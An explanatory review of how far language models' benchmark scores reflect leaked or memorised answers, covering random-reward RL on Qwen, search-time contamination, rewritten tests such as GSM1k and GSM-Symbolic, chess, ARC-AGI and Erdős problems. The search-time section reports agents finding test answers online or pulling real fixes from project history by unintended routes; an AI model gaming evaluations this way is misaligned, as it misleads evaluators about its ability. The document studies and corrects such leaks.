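Qwen could complete many questions from the older tests but none from the two newest, which is strong evidence that the older questions were in its training data. From the same partial questions, it also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500. This is weaker evidence that it had memorised the answers, because it may have recited the rest of each question and then solved it.

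Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on arithmetic problems that a program had generated at random, with 5 or 10 steps each. Many of the answers were long decimals that a model would rarely get exactly right, so the researchers gave partial rewards for close answers. If the model answers $a$ and the correct answer is $b$, the reward is

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

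where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 50.4 instead of 50 would earn about 0.80. With these rewards, Qwen improved steadily. Random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and when the researchers reversed the rewards, its performance collapsed.

The researchers also explain how random rewards could lead a model to give a memorised answer. Their training method limits how far a token's probability should move in one update, typically to 20% in either direction. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, and once it passes a limit, the method tends to push it back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit has any effect, so tokens like this, which make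 up most of a memorised answer, tend to become even more likely.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not superior mathematical ability, caused the gains. Their evidence for a leak is strong, but their experiment does not rule out a contribution from mathematical ability. Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in more than its novelty, and the researchers had to change the reward. The same mechanism would also strengthen a correct answer that the model had worked out and gave a high probability. Part of the gain may have come from neither contamination nor mathematical ability, since the untrained Qwen model did much worse when the questions came in a chat format, and the training largely brought it back to its score without that format.

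Even so, the original claim did not hold up on new problems. Reinforcement learning with correct rewards still improved the Qwen model, which did better on new arithmetic problems than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. That improvement therefore did not depend on leaked questions.

### Answers found during the test

During a test, a model with internet access can open a web page that contains the answer, even if that answer was never in its training data. This is called search-time contamination. A knowledge cutoff does not prevent it, because the page may be newer than the model. It is easier to detect and correct than memorisation, since a memorised answer is hard to remove from the model's weights. A tester can read the log of pages the model visited, block the ones that contain answers and run the question again.

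In 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's score for leaks on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. After improving its checks, Anthropic found 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. It blocked the leaks and ran those questions again, and the model still got 8 of them right. The score for a version with several agents working together fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's system card (its published safety and performance report) describes a similar correction, which lowered that model's score from 82.62% to 82.07%. In that case, 5 of the 11 answers remained correct. These corrections cover only the leaks that Anthropic's checks caught, but they are far too small to explain scores above 80%.

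Leaks are more common on older tests with many copies online. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six sets of medical questions. On the most exposed set, MedMCQA, the main agent they tested came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions online. It was usually right when it found a leaked answer, but it would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test. They compared questions with and without leaks, assuming both groups were equally hard.

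Programming tests have the same weakness. The Center for AI Safety found that agents could look up the real fix in a project's stored history or download the repaired code from GitHub. It hid the history and blocked GitHub before testing, but warned that more capable models might find other ways to get the fix.

Memory can also help a model on a test that is supposed to measure searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts without internet access. This is not necessarily contamination, because a model can answer an obscure question from broad knowledge without having seen the question. On newly written questions that depended on little-known events from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without internet access. With access, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on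 BrowseComp, although people found the two tests about equally demanding. The models' prior knowledge therefore seems to have contributed much more to their BrowseComp scores than any answers they found online.

### Do private tests hold out longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared 56 public and 4 private benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in how saturated they were. A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best models. If leaked questions were the main reason for rising scores, tests whose questions have stayed private should remain difficult for longer.

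They measured this from the scores of the top five models. Let $s_1$ be the best score, $s_5$ the fifth best, and $\text{SE}$ the uncertainty in the difference between them. The saturation index is

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \quad \text{where } R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}.$$

The best score on MATH-500 was 99.2% and the fifth best was 98.2%. With an uncertainty of 3.4 points, $R$ is about 0.30 and the saturation index $S$ is 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. The researchers counted an index of 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

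That count depends on how Akhtar and colleagues estimated uncertainty. They treated a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop very large tests from dominating the results, so the 500 questions of MATH-500 counted as about 22. With all 500, the uncertainty would be about 0.7 points and the index would fall to 0.14, which they class as low. The choice has less effect on the benchmarks' ranking, which is what matters for comparing public and private ones.

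The comparison is still weak because it includes only four private benchmarks. Even if private benchmarks were really half as likely to become saturated as the 60 were overall (24% instead of 48%), there would be about a one in four chance that at least two of the four were saturated, which would make them look no different from the rest.

The index also measures how close the top scores are at one moment, not how quickly they rose. A leak that reached every developer could push all the scores towards 100%, but one that reached only some developers would spread the scores out and make the benchmark look less saturated. Top scores can converge without any leak. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 with top scores of around 79%, which may be because the models have the same weaknesses.

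The study is only weak evidence that leakage is not the main source of progress. But it suggests that keeping questions private is not enough to keep a test useful, because developers who know what kind of question to expect can still train on similar ones.

Results on newly written tasks are better evidence that current models can manage without leaked answers. Vrdoljak and colleagues had engineers write 100 programming tasks for projects they knew well, with fixes that nobody had published, and kept 76 of the tasks private. The typical fix changes 471 lines, and most of the tasks start from code dated August or September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 earned 67.3% of the available marks and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that would be difficult for leading models. The marks include partial credit, and on 80 of the tasks no model got full marks in all five attempts.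 The study gives no scores for older models, so it cannot be used to measure progress since 2024, but leaked fixes cannot explain how the best agents earned about two-thirds of the marks.

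## Do scores hold when known questions are rewritten?

Newly written tasks show what a model can do without leaked answers. They don't show how much its scores on older tests depended on leaks, because the new tasks may be harder. Rewriting a known test avoids this problem if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. A model that recalls answers should do worse when the wording or the numbers change, while one that applies a method should do about as well as before. The gap between the two scores is

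$$\text{gap} = s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{rewritten}}.$$

Some researchers report the drop in score in percentage points, and others report it as a share of the original score. A fall from 90% to 82% and a fall from 10% to 2% are both 8 points, but the first is 9% of the original score and the second is 80%.

A gap can also be luck. Suppose a model has the same chance $p$ of solving any question in either version, and the two versions have $n_1$ and $n_2$ questions. The standard error of the gap is then

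$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)},$$

and luck alone produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors, in either direction, about one time in twenty. For a model that solves 80% of the questions, this threshold is 3.1 points if the versions have 1,319 and 1,205 questions, but 11.1 points if each has only 100. Writing 5,000 new questions based on 100 old ones lowers the threshold only to 7.9 points, because the original score remains uncertain.

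If each new question is a version of an old one, researchers can compare the scores using only the questions where the result changed. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model solves eight only in their original form and two only in their rewritten form. Its score drops by 6 percentage points, but this could be due to chance, since ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as eight to two 11% of the time.

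### New problems of the same kind

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, 1,205 new problems modelled on GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones with a similar number of steps. A second person solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out any problem where the two answers differed. They also dropped some problems so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, since models make more mistakes with large numbers.

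They then checked that the two sets were equally hard. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have trained on GSM8K, also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k, a much larger drop than chance would explain. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of early 2024 showed little or no gap. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, scored 6 points lower but solved more than half of GSM1k, so stored answers can explain only a small part of its score.

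The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a model without a gap may still have seen the test.

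A gap doesn't prove that a model stored the test questions. Models that gave the GSM8K text a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models' published training data contained a few GSM8K problems, yet the models showed almost no gap. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest gaps, although it gave the GSM8K text a fairly low probability. Developers can produce a gap without training on the test questions, for example by training on very similar problems or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on the benchmark.

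### Changing the numbers

Writing 1,205 problems by hand is slow, and once they are public they can end up in training data too. A program can keep producing new versions. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, Annarose M B and colleagues (2024) turned problems from the MATH benchmark into short programs that generate the same problem with different values. They argued that a model that really solves a problem should do equally well on every version, and reported gaps of 58% to 80%. According to The Decoder's *Researchers identify a reasoning gap in large AI models*, they had converted 41.2% of MATH and tested 13 models.

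These gaps are shares of the original score, so the same loss in points looks larger for models that started with low scores. The gaps also grew with the difficulty of the problems, which the researchers took as a sign that models solved the easy ones and remembered the hard ones. But scores are lower on hard problems, which makes the gaps look larger there. New numbers can also make a problem harder. Factorising $x^2 + 5x + 6$ means finding two numbers that add up to 5 and multiply to 6, and most people quickly find 2 and 3. The method is the same for $x^2 + 57x + 782$, but the numbers, 23 and 34, are harder to find. The researchers warned that better prompts or a calculating tool might shrink the gap.

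*Putnam-AXIOM* later applied the same idea to the Putnam, a difficult mathematics contest for university students. It contains 522 Putnam problems and a program that changes the numbers, variable names and wording of problems. All twenty models did worse on the rewritten versions, and the best model's score fell from 42% to 22%. If the program kept the difficulty the same, this is strong evidence that the original scores overstated how well these models could solve such problems.

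In the best-known test of this type, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. In other versions they added conditions that made the problem longer, or a clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows some of their results.

| Model | Original | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
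|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Most models did worse with new names and numbers, and changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. The second column supports this only weakly, because the strongest models' scores dropped little or not at all.

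Mirzadeh and colleagues also thought it telling that Gemma2-9b's score varied by more than 12 points across the 50 sets of rewritten questions. However, if a pupil knew every method but slipped at random on 21% of questions, their scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points, which is larger than Gemma's 3.0.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the open models. For each model they fitted

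$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{template}} + b \times \text{rewritten} + c \times \text{size of numbers},$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer and "rewritten" is 1 for new versions and 0 for originals. The first term allows each template its own difficulty. The size of the numbers is the sum of their base-10 logarithms, so each extra digit adds 1. A question containing 44 and 58 has a size of 3.4, and one with 440 and 580 has a size of 5.4.

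Without the last term, rewriting had a statistically significant effect on only 8 of the 20 models. The rewritten questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight. When Długosz and colleagues asked Phi-2 to write a program instead of doing the sums itself, the gap between its scores on the original and rewritten questions disappeared. It could apparently set up the problems but made arithmetic mistakes. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

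This undermines the general claim about language models, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models had no gap. With only 100 original questions, a real gap of several points can easily go undetected. All 20 models also had fewer than 30 billion parameters.

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted five and answered 185. Showing models eight worked examples of the same question without the extra clause did not generally fix this.

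The answer 185 seems to come from a template in which every number in the question has a use. It was not recalled from memory, because the memorised answer would be 190. Pupils learn the same habit from school exams, which rarely include useless numbers, and some would probably subtract the five as well. The results are also old. The newest model in the study, o1-preview, dates from September 2024, and its score already fell far less than those of the other models.

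### When people do worse too

A gap can combine two effects. If $r$ is the number of points a model loses because it had been recalling answers, and $d$ is the number it loses because the rewritten questions are harder, then

$$\text{gap} = r + d.$$

Researchers can estimate $d$ by giving both versions to people who have seen neither, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. This check becomes more important as the rewriting becomes more drastic.

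In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. In a typical problem, students get sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and must work out the language's rules and translate more sentences. A model that already knows the language can skip this work. The researchers therefore replaced the letters of each language, using rules they wrote by hand for each problem, so that the text was no longer in any real language but the problem could be solved by the same steps.

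The replacement must preserve any pattern that the solution depends on. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i, and *-suz* after o or u. The disguise can swap one pair of vowels for the other, but separating e from i would make the rule much harder to find. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the disguised problems and found that all of them could be solved by the original steps.

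The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but the highest score on the disguised ones was GPT-5's 48%. The gap was largest for widely spoken languages, at 59 points for one Japanese problem and 57 for an Italian one. Recall of published answers can't fully explain the gap, because a few models lost a similar amount on five problems from 2025 that nobody had yet put online. Knowledge of the real languages probably raised their scores on the originals. GPT-4o could translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh even after the researchers had removed the information needed to work it out. A Welsh speaker could do the same without cheating, but the problem is meant to test a different skill.

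The researchers also gave six of the easier problems to 172 people, each of whom saw either an original or a disguised version. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised versions. On the same six problems, the models lost 8.6 points on average, and the reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) lost 5.8. So if people are a fair guide to $d$, the reasoning models lost points because the disguise made the problems harder, and $r$ was about zero. Six easy problems are too few to settle this for the whole test, and unfamiliar spelling may trouble people and models for different reasons. But without the human trial, the whole gap would have looked like a failure to reason.

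*Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports even larger falls on disguised logic questions, averaging between 41% and 49% of the original score on four kinds of task. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One disguise replaces the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8 with Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. These are the second, fourth, fifth and sixth planets from the Sun, so a solver who isn't told the code could reasonably read the series as 2, 4, 5, 6. Even with the code, the solver has an extra step. Two computer science students checked that the questions could be solved, but this doesn't show that they were as easy as before.

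### Passing by template

A small gap between a model's scores on the original and rewritten questions is good evidence that it wasn't reciting answers to particular questions, since a recited answer is wrong once the numbers change. It is much weaker evidence that the model used a general method, because filling in a familiar template also works with new numbers. Suppose a model scores 90% on the original test, with 5 points from recall, 60 from templates and 25 from a general method. With new numbers it scores 85%. A second model that gets 5 points from recall and 85 from a general method would also drop to 85%.

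An examiner has to change the structure of the problem to tell the two models apart. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* with a riddle in which Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model has to work out how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. They tried four pairs of numbers, none above 7, and asked each model every version at least 30 times.

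Most models answered the family question correctly less than 40% of the time. GPT-4o averaged 59% and GPT-4 averaged 48%. GPT-4 was nearly always right with one pair of numbers and nearly always wrong with another, and it answered each version 60 times, so luck cannot explain the difference. The models reliably answered simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, with every pair of numbers. The failures therefore did not come from misreading the numbers or being unable to add 1.

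Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, shortly after the riddle became public, and solved it almost every time. It also succeeded when the riddle was about Bob instead of Alice. But it did badly on a closely related, still unpublished version that mentions both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original riddle had entered the model's training data.

The researchers could not inspect that data, so they reproduced the pattern in a model they could train, Llama 3.1 8B. At first it almost never solved the riddle. After fine-tuning on many examples of the riddle, it solved most versions nearly every time, including the one about Bob, but it still failed on the version with both names. If they had changed only the numbers and the name, they would have concluded that the fine-tuned model had learned to reason about siblings.

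Reasoning models did better, though not consistently. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time, and its accuracy still depended heavily on the numbers in the riddle. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning models scored 94% on MATH-500 but 0.3% on this riddle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were right more than 70% of the time on average across the friends version and two harder ones, and their accuracy varied little when the numbers changed. Their training data are secret and may have included similar riddles.

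The study covers only a handful of related riddles and no model newer than mid-2025, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are now. Its fine-tuning experiment is still useful because it shows directly how a model can pass a rewritten test by following a template. The experiments with deliberately contaminated models also showed that a fine-tuned model's memory of a question can carry over to a reworded copy, so a small gap in scores after rewording doesn't rule out that the question leaked into the training data. New kinds of puzzle, such as those in ARC-AGI, are an attempt to avoid familiar templates altogether.

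### Chess positions, from familiar to random

Chess lets researchers vary how familiar a problem is without changing the rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* uses 500 positions at each of three levels of familiarity. The familiar positions each appear at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. To make less familiar ones, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side and kept only positions that were not in the database. To make unfamiliar ones, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

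Each model received a written description of the position and had to name the best move. The table shows how often its move was illegal. "Moderate reasoning" means that GPT-5 could write out a long chain of reasoning first, while the other models had little or none.

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
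| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning (2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2025) | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

The GPT figures come from moves written as a start square and a target square, and the other two come from standard chess notation. The GPT models showed the same pattern in both notations.

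Move quality followed the same order. The researchers used a chess program to measure how much each move worsened the player's position, and counted an illegal move as a very large loss. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the average loss fell by 71% in familiar positions but by only 9% in random ones. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it fell by 70% in familiar positions and 6% in random ones. The researchers conclude that newer models have mainly improved at what they have already seen, and that models cannot reliably apply even fixed rules in unfamiliar positions.

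Illegal moves are better evidence for this than weak moves, because a strange position may make a good move harder to find but doesn't change how a knight moves. The study had no human players, though it cites an experiment in which both experts and novices spotted checks with an error rate below 1%, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols.

But the random positions differ from the others in more than familiarity. The player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the familiar positions. A player in check must deal with it, so many otherwise legal moves are forbidden. In random positions, the lowest rate of illegal moves for any model was 21.9% with a check and 0.9% without one. Checks therefore account for much of the rise in illegal moves, but not all of it, since GPT-4o's rate in positions without a check still rose from 32.7% at the middle level to 51.7%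 in random positions.

A further problem with Claude's result is that the researchers limited its answers to 1,024 tokens. Claude began to write out its reasoning, despite instructions not to, and reached the limit in 200 of the 500 random positions. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves from 72.0% to 54.3%. The lower figure may be too favourable, since the excluded positions were probably harder than average.

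The study's weakest conclusion is that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss by 77% in familiar positions and by 65% in random ones, and it took about five times as many tokens in the random positions. But the largest reduction, 85%, was at the middle level, where none of the positions were in the database. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves at that level, and its illegal-move rate in random positions fell from 65.0% to 12.4%. Memorised positions cannot explain that improvement. It is better evidence that GPT-5 could apply the rules of chess to unfamiliar positions when allowed to reason about them, although it still made mistakes that a careful beginner would avoid.

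## What do new puzzles and unsolved problems show?

A rewritten question still closely resembles one that the model may have seen. Some tests avoid this problem by asking questions whose answers could not have been in the training data. These include new, private puzzles, unsolved mathematical problems, and questions about events that haven't happened yet. Researchers could also train a model only on data from before a discovery and ask it to make that discovery. In each case, the training data can still contain something that helps, such as the usual form of the puzzles or the idea behind an unpublished proof.

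### ARC-AGI

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed loop with yellow. The puzzles need no language or school knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another.

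*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, traces the scores since then. In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did poorly until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and that year's winning entry scored 24%. In 2026 four teams passed 85% and the best reached 91.25%, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

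The foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of the leading models' progress, even though it scored them on private puzzles. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it supplied the grids as numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. There are 90 ways to assign two of the ten colours to two numbers, so the model is unlikely to have matched both by luck.

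This shows that Gemini 3 had learned the format, which has been public since 2019, but not that any private puzzle had leaked. The foundation's explanation is that a developer can have a model generate puzzles of the same type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones, millions of times. Each private puzzle would then resemble something in the training data without being in it. That is plausible, but the colours alone can't show that any developer did it.

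For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in earlier levels.

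To keep the games different from one another, the designers compared the programs that solve them. Let $|p_A|$ and $|p_B|$ be the lengths of programs that solve games A and B, and let $|p_{AB}|$ be the length of a program that solves both. The designers considered two games too similar if

$$|p_{AB}| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|p_A| + |p_B|\right).$$

If two games each take a 400-line program to solve, and a single 400-line program can solve both, the second game adds nothing new. The designers also checked that a player pressing keys at random for a million moves would not get past any level except the introductory one.

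The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people, so a model that wins by trying everything earns little. People could solve every game, while leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. The scores have since risen very quickly:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Leading models, March 2026 | below 1% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
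| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it saves from one move to the next. The other setup also keeps its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of this change on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The low scores in March were therefore partly due to the testing software.

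The gap between the setups is also some evidence against memorised solutions. A model that had stored the winning moves for a game would have little need for its earlier reasoning, yet GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 30 points lower without it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that GPT-6 Astra wrote out the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track them. The model took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

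Developers have had months to train their models on similar games, however, and such practice could help in either setup. The games are also only semi-private, because the foundation doesn't publish them but has to send each screen to the developer's servers to test a commercial model. A developer could in principle train on those records, which was also the worry about users' experiments in 2023. The result would have some value in either case, since a player who has practised on other games still has to discover the rules of a new one.

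### Old answers to open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, lists them on a website that marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, and Bubeck posted a similar claim. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", because "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post, and Bubeck explained that the model had only searched the literature, though he still thought this valuable.

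It was useful work, but the test Bubeck had proposed in 2023 was to prove something that no human knew how to prove. Others made the same mistake. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts, announced on Christmas Day 2025 that a language model had solved problem 333 on its own. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. The model may have memorised that paper or worked out the answer independently, and it's impossible to tell which from the proof alone.

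In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported on a search through 700 problems marked as open. The team had solved four and found old solutions to nine more. Most of the answers were therefore already in the literature, and an "open" label is weak evidence that an obscure problem has never been solved.

The evidence for original solutions also grew in 2026. On 4 January Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. In May an internal OpenAI model settled the much better-known unit distance problem. Let $u(n)$ be the largest number of pairs that can lie exactly 1 apart when you place $n$ points on a plane. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that $u(n)$ grows only slightly faster than $n$ itself: for every $\delta > 0$,

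$$u(n) \leq n^{1+\delta}$$

once $n$ is large enough. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows.

Memorisation is an especially poor explanation for this result, because mathematicians generally believed the conjecture was true. A model that repeated the prevailing view would have tried to prove it. The counterexample used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, "without any hesitation".

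### How FrontierMath Erdős works

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often models fail, because companies seldom publish their failures. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark meant to measure this. Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose problems he considered important and difficult, and he picked 68 that were open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can use algebra software and an offline collection of mathematics papers.

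The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Nobody has to wait for experts to read each attempt, but the task is harder. OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in that language.

In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and it solved three more. It disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, which cost $47 to $271 each. On most of the problems it never solved, it had two to five attempts. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

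A model whose training ended before August 2026 can't have memorised a solution that nobody had found. It could still have memorised a forgotten solution, but this is less likely here than with obscure problems, because Bloom chose problems that mathematicians consider important. For later models, Epoch AI plans to exclude any problem solved before a model's knowledge cutoff and compare all models on the rest, so the benchmark will shrink as more problems are solved. The first scores show that models could solve some of these problems in September 2026, but successes were uncommon, at least with a budget of $300 and a requirement to use Lean.

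### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ change over time:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0.$$

Here $\nu$ is the fluid's viscosity and $f$ is an outside force, such as the push of a propeller. There is a million-dollar prize for settling whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The prize version allows an outside force as long as it is smooth, according to Quanta Magazine.

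On 8 September 2026 OpenAI proved that blowup can occur under such a force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Two months later the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, making heavy use of AI, proved blowup with no outside force at all ($f = 0$). With Matei Coiculescu, they did the same for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Navier–Stokes proof follows one of the expected routes. The proof builds an approximate blowup numerically and then shows that an exact one lies nearby.

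Buckmaster disputes how OpenAI came to its September proof. He and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been developing Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method. Terence Tao explained on 8 September 2026 that the method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow, so that the existing flow amplifies each new one. Earlier results of this kind had needed a rougher force, but Alpöge and Buckmaster obtained theirs with a smooth one for several fluid equations, including Euler's. They published sooner than planned, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster's post came hours before OpenAI's announcement.

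Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about this unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool, but the company says prompts he entered in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI rejected all the allegations.

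Unpublished work could have reached the agents through training or through people. If OpenAI had trained the model on Buckmaster's prompts, the model might have picked up an idea from them. The experiments with planted test questions suggest that a model can seldom recite a long argument after training on only a few copies in a huge collection of text, but a hint is much shorter than a proof and might be easier to retain. Only OpenAI could check its training records for the prompts.

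Staff could have helped the agents without any training if they learned which method was working and told the agents to try it. In research, knowing which approach will succeed can save most of the effort. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach was already known, so OpenAI's staff or its model could also have chosen it independently. The agents' instructions and working notes would be the best evidence of how the approach was chosen.

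Even if Buckmaster is right, the model didn't recite a published proof, because there wasn't one. The dispute is about how much of the discovery belongs to the model, and OpenAI's written account doesn't resolve this either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof and its written proof don't correspond. The theorem is still proved, but the written proof may not describe the argument that the computer checked.

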